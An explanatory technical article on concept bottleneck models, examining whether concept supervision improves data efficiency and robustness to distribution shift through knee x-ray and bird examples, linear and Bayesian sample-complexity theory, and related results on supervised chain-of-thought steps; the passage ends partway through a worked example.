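# Does concept supervision make models learn from fewer examples and withstand distribution shift?

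## What is concept supervision, and why might it help a model generalize?

In ordinary supervised learning, each training example pairs an input, such as a photograph, with a label that a machine-learning model learns to predict. Concept supervision adds labels for several concepts, meaning attributes of the input that people have names for, such as "black wing" in a photograph of a bird. Much of the interest in the method comes from interpretability, because a person can read the predicted concepts and correct the wrong ones. Its advocates also expect it to help models generalize, both by learning from fewer examples and by holding up better when conditions change.

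Radiologists, for example, rate the severity of knee osteoarthritis from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale by looking for particular findings in x-rays. *Risk factors associated with knee osteoarthritis severity* describes grade 2 as definite osteophytes (bone spurs) and possible narrowing of the joint space, and grade 4 as large osteophytes, marked narrowing, severe sclerosis (hardened bone) and definite deformity. A conventional neural network learns to predict the grade directly from the pixels. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained networks that first predict ten findings and then compute the grade from those predictions. The findings are joint-space narrowing on the inner and outer side of the knee, plus bone spurs and sclerosis on each side of both the thigh bone and the shin bone. The x-rays, 36,369 observations from 4,172 patients, came from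 the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study for which radiologists had already recorded the findings.

### The model and its training

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) consists of two functions. The concept predictor $g$ maps an input $x$, made up of $d$ numbers, to $k$ predicted concepts $\hat{c} = g(x)$. The label predictor $f$ maps those to a predicted label, so that

$$\hat{y} = f(g(x)).$$

The input can affect the label only by way of the $k$ concept values, hence "bottleneck". Nobody has to supply concepts once training is over, since the model predicts them itself. Koh and colleagues' recipe for converting an existing network is short: resize one layer to $k$ units, then add a training penalty that ties each unit to one concept. (Some later papers swap the letters $f$ and $g$.)

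Training means choosing $f$ and $g$ to make a loss, a measure of error, as small as possible. Write $L_C$ for the loss on a concept, $L_Y$ for the loss on the label, and $c_{ij}$ for the true value of concept $j$ in example $i$. Koh and colleagues compared three procedures. Independent training fits the two parts separately, each on true values:

$$\hat{g} = \arg\min_g \sum_{i,j} L_C(g_j(x_i), c_{ij}), \qquad \hat{f} = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y(f(c_i), y_i).$$

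Sequential training fits $\hat{g}$ in the same way and then freezes it. With $\hat{c}_i = \hat{g}(x_i)$ for the concepts that it predicts in example $i$, the label predictor is the $f$ that minimizes

$$\sum_i L_Y(f(\hat{c}_i), y_i).$$

Joint training fits both parts at once, with a weight $\lambda > 0$ on the concepts:

$$\hat{f}, \hat{g} = \arg\min_{f,g} \sum_i \Big[ L_Y(f(g(x_i)), y_i) + \lambda \sum_j L_C(g_j(x_i), c_{ij}) \Big].$$

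As $\lambda$ shrinks toward zero, joint training turns into ordinary training without concepts; as it grows, joint training approaches the sequential procedure.

The choice between independent, sequential and joint training matters for generalization. Independent training keeps the label predictor $f$ closest to the human meaning of the concepts, but *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) describes a mismatch between the true concepts $f$ learns from and the predicted ones it later receives, which include mistakes. Sequential training removes this mismatch. Joint training also lets the label loss change the learned concepts, which can raise label accuracy but can also make a unit match the concept it is named for less closely.

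CBMs also differ in what they pass through the bottleneck. A "hard" CBM passes only zeros and ones, while a "soft" one passes probabilities or raw scores. A score such as 0.83 can carry more information than a plain yes. When predicted concepts carry information about the label beyond the concepts themselves, researchers call it leakage.

To judge whether any of this helps, one needs models to compare with. The standard model in Koh and colleagues' work has the same layers as the CBM but minimizes only $\sum_i L_Y(f(g(x_i)), y_i)$, so its middle layer can represent anything. The multitask model receives the concept labels without the bottleneck. Its shared layers $h$ feed two outputs side by side, $a$ for the label and $b$ for the concepts, and training minimizes

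$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y(a(h(x_i)), y_i) + \mu \sum_j L_C(b_j(h(x_i)), c_{ij}) \Big],$$

where $\mu$ weights the concepts. Its label prediction need not depend on its concept predictions at all. If a multitask model gains as much over the standard model as a CBM does, the credit belongs to the extra labels.

### Origins

The two-stage design is older than its name. In *Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer*, Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009) wanted to recognize animals for which they had no training images. They assembled over 30,000 images of 50 kinds of animal and a table of how strongly people associate each kind with 85 attributes. A system that has learned the attributes from some animals can then identify a new one from its row in the table. In the same year, in *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, Kumar, Berg and colleagues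 (2009) trained 65 classifiers for describable traits such as age or hair color, and a final classifier that compared the trait scores of two photographs to decide whether they showed the same person. They wanted traits that would stay the same across changes in pose, lighting and expression, and they paid online workers less than $5,000 for over 125,000 labels on which workers agreed. Neural networks trained directly from input to label soon overtook such systems in accuracy, and the approach survived mainly in few-shot learning, where each class has only a handful of examples. Koh and colleagues revived it for ordinary supervised learning in 2020 and offered early evidence on both data efficiency and changed backgrounds. Their definition is still in use, for example in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), which criticizes the cost of labeling concepts in every image. Some newer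 models avoid that cost by taking concept scores from a language model and an image–text model.

### The data-efficiency claim

The data-efficiency claim is that concept supervision lowers sample complexity, the number of training examples a model needs to reach a given error with a given probability. Because many classes share concepts, an example of one class also helps the model learn others, so each class needs fewer examples of its own.

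Koh and colleagues' second dataset, Caltech-UCSD Birds, has 11,788 photographs of 200 species. About half are used for testing, which leaves about 30 per species for training. A standard model has only those 30 or so photographs to learn each species from. The concept predictor has more examples of each attribute, because Koh and colleagues kept only the 112 attributes that occur in at least ten species. "Black wing", for example, has roughly 300 or more positive training examples. The label predictor then has to learn which combination of attributes goes with which species.

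That last step can require very few labeled examples. The bird attributes are class-level concept labels: if most photographs of crows have the label "black wing", every crow gets it, whatever the individual image shows. All crows then have the same list of attributes, so if the concept predictor made no mistakes, one labeled crow would be enough to learn the list, provided no other species had the same one. Lampert and colleagues' unseen animals are the extreme case, because the list is given in advance and no images of them are needed. Cordelia Schmid and her co-authors made the same argument for attributes before the term CBM existed, saying that attributes let classes share parameters, which matters most when data are scarce.

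The knee x-rays have only a few grades, so sharing concepts between classes explains less there. The more natural argument is that the label predictor has a much smaller input. It works with ten numbers, while an x-ray of 512 by 512 pixels contains 262,144.

Concept supervision requires more labels per example, so a model that learns from fewer examples may not need fewer labels. For each knee x-ray used to train the concept model, someone has to record ten findings as well as a grade. Koh and colleagues argue that this can be practical because obtaining another x-ray may mean another procedure on a patient, whereas a doctor already looking at the film can note the findings with little extra work. Where images are plentiful and annotators are expensive, the same reasoning favors using more images with fewer labels each.

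### What can change between training and use

The data-efficiency claim assumes that a model is used on the same kind of data it was trained on, but the two often differ. This difference is called distribution shift. It occurs, for example, when a network trained on one hospital's x-rays is used at another hospital with different machines and patients.

Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts*, distinguish two kinds of shift. A low-level shift, such as noise, blur or coarse pixels, changes how the inputs look but not their true concepts. A trained reader can still see a bone spur in a grainy x-ray. A concept-level shift changes how often concepts occur together or with each label. For instance, bone spurs and severe narrowing will appear together more often in a surgical ward than in a general clinic. Choi and colleagues'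 own example is a bird photographed with land behind it instead of water. This is a concept-level shift if the list of concepts includes "water", but not if it names only parts of the bird, because then none of the listed concepts change.

Distribution shifts do the most damage to models that rely on a spurious correlation, an association with the label that holds in the training data but fails afterwards. According to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, researchers trained networks that could "predict" from the Osteoarthritis Initiative's knee x-rays whether a patient abstained from beer. The networks relied on cues such as differences in equipment and markers of the clinic, which would not predict drinking at a clinic outside the study. *SHORTKIT-ML* cites a more dangerous example, in which a model treats a chest drain as a sign of a collapsed lung.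 The drain is a treatment, so a model that relies on it will miss patients who haven't been treated yet.

Average accuracy can hide such failures, but worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst, exposes them. The usual example is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa and colleagues introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). Its four groups combine two classes, waterbirds and landbirds, with two backgrounds, water and land. If 95 of every 100 birds appear on their usual background, a model that uses only the background scores 95% on average but 0% on waterbirds over land. Researchers now commonly report both figures, as *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) does.

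### The robustness claim

The robustness claim is conditional: if the relation between concepts and label stays fixed while backgrounds change, a model whose label predictor receives only concepts should keep its accuracy. It helps to think of an input as *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) does, as the product of some concepts and some "nuisances", which for a bird photograph would include the scenery. If the concept predictor is always right, the model's accuracy is

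$$\sum_c P(c)\, P(y = f(c) \mid c),$$

where the sum runs over all combinations of concepts. The nuisances do not appear in it. Scenery can change as much as it likes, and as long as $P(c)$ and $P(y \mid c)$ stay the same, so does the accuracy. The formula also marks a limit. If hard cases become more common, $P(c)$ changes and average accuracy can fall, even though the model treats each combination exactly as well as before.

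Real concept predictors make mistakes, so the claim needs a reason why $g$ should not pick up the background itself. Koh and colleagues again point to the fact that species share concepts. Suppose that every robin in the training data appears against the sky and every cuckoo on a forest path. A standard model can identify the species from the scenery. But many species have black wings, so the concept "black wing" appears against many backgrounds and is less strongly linked to any one of them.

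### What the claims assume

Koh and colleagues did not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust. The claims that concept supervision helps models learn from fewer examples and withstand distribution shift both depend on conditions, and one condition can fail while the others hold.

The concept set $C$ has to be complete, meaning that it carries all the information about the label $Y$ that the input $X$ contains. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) write this as $I(X;Y) \le I(C;Y)$, where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. When two species share every attribute on the list, no amount of training data will let a strict CBM tell them apart, and a standard model with enough examples will overtake it. Robustness suffers too, because the best guess between the two species depends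 on which is more common, and that can change from place to place. Under Choi and colleagues' definition, a set is complete only if a single label predictor works both before and after the shift. Even the ten knee concepts are somewhat incomplete. They omit bony deformity, which is part of the definition of grade 4, and Koh and colleagues had to merge grades 0 and 1 because the recorded findings could not separate most of the cases. Many recent designs make up for missing concepts by letting other information flow around the bottleneck. This recovers accuracy, but the argument for robustness assumes that the label predictor receives only concepts, which is no longer true in these designs.

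The concept predictor has to be accurate. For data efficiency, it must become accurate from few examples, which is hard when a concept is rare. Koh and colleagues dropped eight knee findings, including cysts, because each was absent from at least 95% of the training x-rays. For robustness, the predictor must also stay accurate after the shift. A good score before the shift doesn't guarantee this because, as they point out, a predictor that relies on a spurious correlation in the training data can still score well if the held-out data contain the same correlation.

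The robustness claim also assumes that the relation between concepts and label stays the same when the data shifts. For the knee, this nearly holds by definition, because radiologists assign the grade from the findings. Other concepts only correlate with the label. Koh and colleagues imagine a model that uses swelling to predict arthritis, although swelling does not cause it. Using swelling can improve predictions for patients like those in the training data. But in a sports clinic, where knees swell for other reasons, the same model could detect every swollen knee correctly and still get the diagnosis wrong.

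## When does the theory say that concept labels save data?

Koh and colleagues supported the data-efficiency claim with a proof for one simple case, in which every relation is linear and all noise is Gaussian. Real images are much more complex, but this case shows where a saving in data comes from and how large it can be.

### Linear regression with concepts

The input $X$ is a row of $d$ independent Gaussian numbers, each with variance $\sigma_X^2$. The $k$ concepts $C$ depend on the input, and the label $Y$ depends on the concepts:

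$$C = XB + \epsilon_1, \qquad Y = Cb + \epsilon_2.$$

Here $B$ is a $d \times k$ matrix and $b$ is a column of $k$ weights. Each concept has independent noise with variance $\sigma_C^2$, and the label has noise with variance $\sigma_Y^2$. To simplify the algebra, Koh and colleagues also assume that $b$ has length one and that the columns of $B$ are orthonormal, meaning they have length one and are perpendicular to each other.

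Substituting one equation into the other gives $Y = XBb + \epsilon_1 b + \epsilon_2$. The two noise terms can't be predicted from $X$, so the best predictor is $XBb$, and its mean squared error is $\sigma_C^2 + \sigma_Y^2$. A fitted model has a larger error because it has to estimate the weights, and the amount above this minimum is its excess error.

The standard model estimates the $d$ weights $v = Bb$ directly, by least squares, from $n$ pairs of input and label. From its point of view the concept noise and the label noise are one lump of noise, and its excess error is

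$$E_{\text{standard}} = \frac{d\,(\sigma_C^2 + \sigma_Y^2)}{n-d-1}.$$

Roughly speaking, every weight costs one $n$th of the noise variance.

The CBM in this analysis uses independent training. One regression of $C$ on $X$ gives an estimate $\hat{B}$, another regression of $Y$ on the true concepts gives $\hat{b}$, and the prediction is $X\hat{B}\hat{b}$. The error in the combined weights splits into three parts:

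$$\hat{B}\hat{b} - Bb = B(\hat{b}-b) + (\hat{B}-B)\,b + (\hat{B}-B)(\hat{b}-b).$$

The two regressions use separate data, so their errors are independent and average to zero. The cross products therefore also average to zero, and the squared sizes of the parts add up.

The label predictor's error, $B(\hat{b}-b)$, contributes

$$\sigma_Y^2 \cdot \frac{\sigma_X^2}{\sigma_X^2+\sigma_C^2} \cdot \frac{k}{n-k-1}.$$

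Only $k$ weights need to be estimated here, and label noise is the only source of error in the estimates. The middle fraction is below one because the true concepts vary more than their predictable part $XB$, and a regression is more precise when its inputs vary more.

The concept predictor's error, $(\hat{B}-B)b$, contributes

$$\sigma_C^2 \cdot \frac{d}{n-d-1}.$$

Each of the $k$ concepts has an excess error of this size. The label predictor combines the concepts with weights whose squares sum to one, and the errors are independent, so the combined excess error is no larger than that of a single concept. It therefore doesn't gain another factor of $k$, even though the concept predictor has $d \times k$ weights to learn.

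What remains is the product of the two errors. It contributes

$$\sigma_C^2\,\frac{d}{n-d-1} \cdot \frac{\sigma_Y^2}{\sigma_X^2+\sigma_C^2} \cdot \frac{k}{n-k-1}.$$

In the published proof, the last numerator is 1 instead of $k$ because the proof drops the factor when it takes the trace of a $k \times k$ matrix. The mistake does not affect the final result, since the product shrinks like $1/n^2$ while the other contributions shrink like $1/n$, but it can matter in small samples. With ten concepts, $\sigma_X^2 = \sigma_Y^2 = 1$, $\sigma_C^2 = 0.1$ and only 21 examples for the label predictor, the product is about 91% as large as the concept predictor's error, whereas the printed formula gives 9%.

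Write $s$ for the fraction $\sigma_X^2/(\sigma_X^2+\sigma_C^2)$ in the label predictor's error, which is at most one. As $n$ grows, the ratio of the two models' excess errors approaches

$$\frac{\sigma_C^2 + s\,(k/d)\,\sigma_Y^2}{\sigma_C^2+\sigma_Y^2} \;\le\; \frac{\sigma_C^2 + (k/d)\,\sigma_Y^2}{\sigma_C^2+\sigma_Y^2}.$$

Concept noise adds error in all $d$ dimensions for both models. Label noise also adds error in all $d$ dimensions for the standard model, but in only $k$ dimensions for the CBM. Concept labels therefore save data only by reducing the error from label noise.

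### What the ratio amounts to

With 500 inputs and 10 concepts, $k/d = 0.02$. If the concept noise has variance 0.1 and the label noise has variance 1, the ratio is at most $(0.02 + 0.1)/1.1 \approx 0.109$. Because both excess errors shrink like $1/n$, the CBM needs at most about 11% as many examples to reach a given excess error. If the two variances are swapped, the bound becomes $(0.002 + 1)/1.1 \approx 0.911$, which guarantees a saving of only about 9%. Concepts help most when people can label them reliably from the input but the final label is noisy.

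Even in the favorable case, the CBM saves inputs but not labels. It uses 11% as many examples as the standard model, but each example needs 11 labels (ten concepts and the final label), so it uses up to 1.2 times as many labels. In the swapped case, it uses about ten times as many.

Koh and colleagues give the CBM a separate set of $n$ examples for each regression, $2n$ in all, and the standard model only $n$. The limit stays the same if both regressions use the same $n$ fully labeled examples, because the label noise is independent of the inputs and the concepts. However, splitting $n$ examples into two halves doubles the CBM's excess error, so 0.911 becomes 1.82.

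### Why the bound stays below one, and what would break it

A matrix with $d$ rows cannot have more than $d$ orthonormal columns, so $k \le d$ and the ratio can't exceed one. The deeper reason is that the setup meets two of the conditions the CBM needs. The concepts are complete, since the input affects the label only through them, and the model is correctly specified, since the true and fitted relations are both linear. Both models therefore converge on the same best predictor $XBb$ and differ only in how fast they do so.

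Assuming linearity also hides the effect of training the label predictor on true concepts and then giving it predicted ones. With a linear rule, this mismatch causes no bias, because $Cb$ equals the predicted concepts times $b$ on average. With a curved rule, it does. For example, if the label is the square of a single concept, an independently trained CBM outputs $(XB)^2$, which is too low by $\sigma_C^2$ on average, however much data it has.

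An incomplete concept set increases the CBM's error more. Suppose that the label also depends directly on the input, $Y = Cb + Xw + \epsilon_2$, where $w$ is at right angles to every column of $B$, so none of the concepts cover it. To the CBM, $Xw$ is noise, so its excess error never falls below the variance of $Xw$, $\sigma_M^2$. The standard model's excess error goes to zero as the training set grows, so the ratio of the CBM's excess error to the standard model's grows without limit.

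Incomplete concepts can still save data. In the favorable example above, with $\sigma_X^2 = 1$, the CBM stays ahead until about 5,400 examples if the missing part has variance 0.1, and until about 50,000 if it has variance 0.01. Most real concept sets are somewhat incomplete, so the advantage should be largest when data are scarce and should eventually reverse. This fits the results in *A Theoretical Design of Concept Sets* (Luyten and van der Schaar, 2024), where CBMs beat models built directly on the underlying image features particularly when there was little data.

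The method of fitting matters too, since a Bayesian analysis finds a cost where least squares finds a saving.

### Attribute codes

An older analysis fits categories such as bird species better. In *Zero-Shot Learning with Semantic Output Codes*, Palatucci, Pomerleau and colleagues (2009) studied a system in which each class has a code, a list of $p$ yes-or-no attributes. A separate linear classifier predicts each attribute from the $d$ input numbers, and the system picks the class whose code has the fewest mismatches with the predictions.

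Codes that lie far apart leave room for mistakes. Suppose that the system can get $t$ attributes wrong and still land nearest to the right class. It is then enough, on average, for each attribute classifier to have an error rate of $t/p$. By a standard bound, a classifier reaches that rate with probability $1-\delta$ if it has at least

$$\frac{p}{t}\left[4\log\frac{2}{\delta} + 8(d+1)\log\frac{13p}{t}\right]$$

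examples. The number of classes does not appear in this formula. It enters only through $t$, because squeezing more classes into the same attributes brings their codes closer together. This makes precise the intuition that species can share what a model learns about black wings.

For 100 attributes and 500 inputs, the formula gives a requirement of millions of examples if the system can tolerate one mistake, and hundreds of thousands if it can tolerate ten. Worst-case bounds of this kind are too loose for planning a dataset. The roughly fifteenfold difference between the two figures is more informative, because it shows that redundant concepts greatly reduce the number of examples required.

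The guarantee is weaker than it looks. Palatucci and colleagues multiply three probabilities: that all $p$ classifiers reach their target accuracy, that together they make at most $t$ mistakes on a given input, and that no wrong class lies closer than the right one. With $p = 100$ and $t = 10$, the classifiers make ten mistakes on average, so they stay within the limit only 58% of the time. Even with $\delta = 0.001$, the guaranteed probability of predicting the correct class is at most about 53%. A stronger guarantee requires more accurate classifiers, and therefore more examples than the formula gives.

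They tried the approach on brain scans of nine people thinking about words. After training on 58 words, the system had to decide which of two new words a scan belonged to, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The system was right 80.9% of the time when the codes came from people's answers to 218 questions, such as whether you can hold the object, and 69.7% when they came from how often each word occurs alongside 5,000 common words.

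Mazzetto, Menghini and colleagues (2022), in *Tight Lower Bounds on Worst-Case Guarantees for Zero-Shot Learning with Attributes*, object that Palatucci and colleagues treat attributes as if a system learned each one independently, although attributes depend on each other, and give every member of a class the same code. Mazzetto and colleagues instead start from a table of how often each class shows each attribute, and ask how large the error can be even if every attribute detector is perfect.

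Their smallest example has two classes and two attributes, and every entry in the table is one half, meaning that half the members of each class have each attribute. Two different cases could produce this table. In the first, members of one class have both attributes or neither, while members of the other have exactly one, so counting attributes separates the classes perfectly. In the second, members of both classes have both attributes or neither, so no rule based on the attributes can beat a coin toss.

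Labeled examples of every class help a CBM because they provide evidence of which case applies. In the separable case, the CBM can learn the rule if its label predictor is flexible enough. A linear predictor, like the one Koh and colleagues used for birds, cannot represent "exactly one of the two". In the hopeless case, the concepts are incomplete and more labels won't help.

### Failures that need several errors at once

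In *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016), who work at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, use redundancy to argue that a system made of meaningful parts can need exponentially fewer examples than one trained end to end. They are concerned with extremely rare failures.

Suppose a car's software may fail on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs. Telling a system that fails at rate $\varepsilon$ from one that fails at rate $2\varepsilon$ requires seeing some failures, and even at the higher rate the first failure appears after $1/(2\varepsilon)$ examples on average. Checking an end-to-end system therefore takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ examples, not counting those used for training.

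Now suppose that the failure occurs only if $T$ separate events $z_1, \dots, z_T$ coincide. For instance, a collision may require that the camera system misses a car, that the radar system misses it too, and that the car is in a dangerous position. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call an event $c$-approximately independent of others if their occurrence raises its probability at most by a factor $c$. If this holds for each event given the earlier ones, then

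$$P(\text{failure}) \le c^T \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(z_t).$$

With three events at one in a million each and $c = 1.1$, the bound is about $1.3 \times 10^{-18}$.

We need only enough data to check each event separately, so $m$ examples can support a bound far below $1/m$. If an event never happens in $m$ examples, then with probability $1-\delta$ its rate is at most $4\log(1/\delta)/m$. Showing with 95% confidence that each of the three events has a rate of at most one in a million takes about 16 million examples in which none of them occurs. Checking a failure rate of $10^{-18}$ directly would take around $10^{18}$ examples.

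The argument depends on $c$, which Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume rather than estimate. They defend the assumption with arguments about traffic, for example that a car right in front is easier to detect than one far away. But a rare kind of fog, present in one of every 100 million images, could make all three events happen together. Each event could still have a rate of one in a million, but the system would fail at a rate of at least $10^{-8}$, more than seven billion times the bound, and $c$ would have to be at least 10,000. A sample of 16 million images would most likely contain no such fog. Measuring $c$ directly would require observing the errors occur together, which takes as much data as the argument was meant to avoid.

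Concept predictors are especially prone to this problem because they usually share one network and always receive the same image as input. If two species' codes differ in five attributes, and each attribute is predicted wrongly 3% of the time, confusing the species takes at least three errors. If the errors are independent, this happens in about one in 3,900 images. If the errors all occur on the same blurred photographs, it happens in 3% of images, as often as for species that differ in a single attribute.

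The bound also covers only failures in which some module goes wrong. For the whole system, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua add up the modules' failure rates, double the sum, and add the probability that the system fails although every module worked. They give a burst tire as an example of such a failure and assume that this probability is close to zero. In a CBM, the corresponding term is the error that remains when all concepts are right. This error comes from an incomplete concept set or a wrong label predictor, so predicting the individual concepts more accurately does not reduce it.

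### Supervised intermediate steps

Recent theory about language models addresses the same question in a different setting. These models produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and often write a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. A developer can train them on the answers alone or on the steps as well. The steps resemble concept labels because both give information about what comes between the input and the final output.

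*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) models step-by-step reasoning as applying one unknown function $T$ times to reach the answer, each time producing the next token from the text so far. The paper measures the richness of the set of candidate functions by its VC dimension $D$, the largest number of inputs that the candidates can label in every possible way. If the learner sees only answers, the number of examples it needs can grow in proportion to $D \cdot T$. For some sets of functions, any learner with fewer than $DT/2$ examples will probably be wrong at least a quarter of the time. If the learner sees the steps, about $D \log T$ examples are enough.

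One worked solution with $T$ steps contains $T$ examples of the same function, so $m$ solutions show how it behaves on $mT$ pieces of text. Without the steps, the learner has to consider every path that could have led to the answer, and each example can have $2^T$ such paths.

*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, April 2026) removes the logarithm. For any set of functions with finite VC dimension and a finite set of tokens, the number of examples needed with supervised steps does not depend on $T$. Without supervised steps, the number can grow with $T$ at almost any rate between constant and linear. So supervising a thousand steps may reduce the number of examples needed by a factor of around a thousand, or hardly at all, depending on the functions.

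The theorems assume that the same function produces every step, so each step gives the learner more information about that function. Joshi and colleagues point out that if every step has its own function, the data needed must grow in proportion to $T$, even when the learner sees the steps. A CBM is of this second type, because detecting a black wing, detecting a hooked beak and predicting species from attributes all take different functions. The theorems therefore don't imply that a CBM can add concepts without needing more data. Sharing a network among the concepts may recover part of the benefit, but the theorems don't guarantee it.

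A theory by Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, fits concepts better, because it allows the intermediate label to be any extra observation. It starts from the candidate models that get the final label wrong on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs. For each of them, let $q$ be the fraction of inputs on which it agrees with the truth on both the label and the extra observation. Such a model survives $m$ training examples with probability $q^m$. With $N$ candidates in total, the number of examples that suffices is

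$$m = \frac{\log N + \log(1/\delta)}{I(\varepsilon)}, \qquad I(\varepsilon) = \min\,(-\log q),$$

where the minimum runs over all the bad candidates. Without extra labels the denominator is about $\varepsilon$. Suppose that every model that misnames 1% of birds also gets some attribute wrong on 20% of them. Then $I(\varepsilon)$ is $-\log 0.8 \approx 0.22$ instead of 0.01, and 22 times fewer examples will do.

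The candidates for a CBM usually include one with a perfect concept predictor and a slightly wrong label predictor. Concept labels can never rule it out. Because $I(\varepsilon)$ is a minimum over candidates, this one is enough to make it no better than $\varepsilon$, and the bound then shows no gain. The gain returns if somebody supplies the label rule in advance, as in Lampert and colleagues' table of animals, or if the possible rules are few and different enough that a handful of examples identifies the right one. A task with ten findings and a few knee grades comes closer to this second condition than one with 112 attributes and 200 species, unless each species has a fixed code.

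Altabaa and colleagues also show when extra labels can hurt. As long as some candidate fits both the final labels and the extra labels perfectly, $I(\varepsilon)$ is at least $\varepsilon$, so the extra labels do no harm. If the candidates can fit the final labels but not the extra ones, fitting both together may give no guarantee, even though fitting the final labels alone would have worked. This risk arises when annotators judge a concept from a patient's history and it isn't visible in the x-ray.

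*Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel, 2026) studies noisy steps, which are random draws, so a training example shows one outcome and not the underlying probability. Supervised steps still never require more examples than answers alone, since a learner can ignore them. But the comparison with learning a single step no longer holds, because at equal accuracy, learning from full chains can take arbitrarily many times more examples. A bound still holds, but it requires each of $M$ steps to be learned $M$ times more accurately. For one natural family, in which a logistic rule takes the last $d$ tokens as input, chains of $d^2$ steps still reduce the requirement from about $d^2/\varepsilon$ examples to about $d/\varepsilon$. Annotators who disagree about a "rufous" belly produce labels more like these random draws than like the exact steps in the earlier theorems.

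The benefit that carries over most readily may be computational. Joshi and colleagues prove that, for a simple family of linear rules, a learner who sees the steps can find a good model in reasonable time. If common cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient method can learn these rules from answers alone, and this can be true even when the answers contain enough information in principle. *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (2026) reaches a similar result without requiring a full record of the steps. Its target is a circuit of many layers that may be as complex as a cryptographic function, and it becomes efficiently learnable given enough extra labels, each a majority vote over randomly chosen parts of a layer. This is closer to labeling bird photographs, where the attributes are a partial and somewhat arbitrary selection of the intermediate features between the pixels and the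 species.

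## Why does a Bayesian analysis find a cost where least squares finds a saving?

In the linear example of Koh and colleagues, when the training set is large, concept labels can reduce the error on the final label but cannot increase it. Hayashi and Sawada (2023), in *Bayesian Generalization Error in Linear Neural Networks with Concept Bottleneck Structure*, used Bayesian methods to analyze nearly the same kind of network. With 20 inputs and five concepts, their formulas give a CBM more than five times the error of the same network trained without concept labels. The two results are compatible because the Bayesian error includes mistakes on the concepts, while the least-squares error includes only mistakes on the final label.

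### The effective number of parameters

Ordinary training settles on one value for each of a network's parameters, whereas a Bayesian learner considers all possible settings. It starts from a prior, which gives every setting a probability before any data arrive. It then raises the probability of settings that fit the data and predicts with the weighted average of them all. Hayashi and Sawada define the error after $n$ examples, $G_n$, as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the true ones. With Gaussian noise of known variance, this is essentially half the excess squared error divided by that variance.

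Sumio Watanabe, who developed the theory behind their analysis, proved that for large $n$ the average error is

$$\mathbb{E}[G_n] \approx \frac{\lambda}{n},$$

where $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient. (It has nothing to do with the weight $\lambda$ in joint training.) Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, explains the coefficient by how plentiful good settings are. The share of settings whose error is at most $\varepsilon$ shrinks roughly like $\varepsilon^\lambda$ as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. A large $\lambda$ means that nearly correct settings are rare, so the learner needs more data to single them out.

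Suppose a model has one parameter $w$ and its error is $w^2$. The settings with error at most $\varepsilon$ form an interval of length $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. If the model instead has two parameters, $a$ and $b$, and its error is $a^2b^2$, then every setting with $a = 0$ or $b = 0$ has zero error. The area of the settings with error at most $\varepsilon$ still shrinks like $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, apart from a logarithmic factor, so $\lambda$ is again $1/2$ even though the model has twice as many parameters.

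When exactly one parameter setting is correct and the error grows quadratically in every direction around it, $\lambda$ is half the number of parameters, so one can read $2\lambda$ as the effective number of parameters. In neural networks, this is usually smaller than the actual number because many settings compute the same function. For example, doubling all the weights in one layer of a linear network and halving those in the next leaves the function unchanged. The coefficient also depends on the data, as Furman and Lau (2024) point out in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, so the same network can have few effective parameters for one task and many for another.

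### One correct setting instead of many

Hayashi and Sawada study a network with $N$ inputs, $K$ concepts and $M$ outputs. A $K \times N$ matrix $B$ turns inputs into concepts, and an $M \times K$ matrix $A$ turns concepts into the label:

$$c = Bx + \text{noise}, \qquad y = ABx + \text{noise}.$$

Without concept labels, the data constrain only the product $AB$. One can multiply $B$ by any invertible matrix and $A$ by its inverse, and the predictions stay the same. Concept labels remove this freedom, because a perfect fit now requires $B$ to equal the true matrix $B_0$. The only remaining requirement is $AB_0 = A_0B_0$, from which Hayashi and Sawada conclude that $A$ must equal the true $A_0$. One setting is left, so the coefficient is half the number of weights:

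$$\lambda_{\text{CBM}} = \frac{(M+N)K}{2}.$$

If the label is one of $M$ classes, $M - 1$ replaces $M$.

The conclusion about $A$ holds only if no row of $B_0$ is a linear combination of the others, a condition the theorem omits. If two concepts depended on the input in the same way, the label predictor could shift weight from one to the other without changing any prediction. When only $r$ of the $K$ rows are independent, the same argument gives a coefficient of $(NK + Mr)/2$. The difference is minor with a single output. But Hayashi and Sawada's plots use one input and ten outputs, so $r$ cannot exceed one, and a CBM with five concepts has a coefficient of 7.5 rather than 27.5.

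The theorem covers joint training. Hayashi and Sawada note that independent training also leaves a single correct setting, while sequential training needs a new theory because its prior depends on the data. They argue that the linear case is relevant because developers often freeze a large pretrained network and train only a small linear model on its features. A bigger limitation is that the theorem describes Bayesian averaging, while most networks are trained step by step with gradient descent. According to Levine, it is still an open question whether the learning coefficient predicts which solutions gradient descent finds.

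### Twenty inputs, five concepts and one label

Take $N = 20$, $K = 5$ and $M = 1$, with five concepts that depend on the input in independent ways. The network has 105 weights, so the CBM's coefficient is 52.5.

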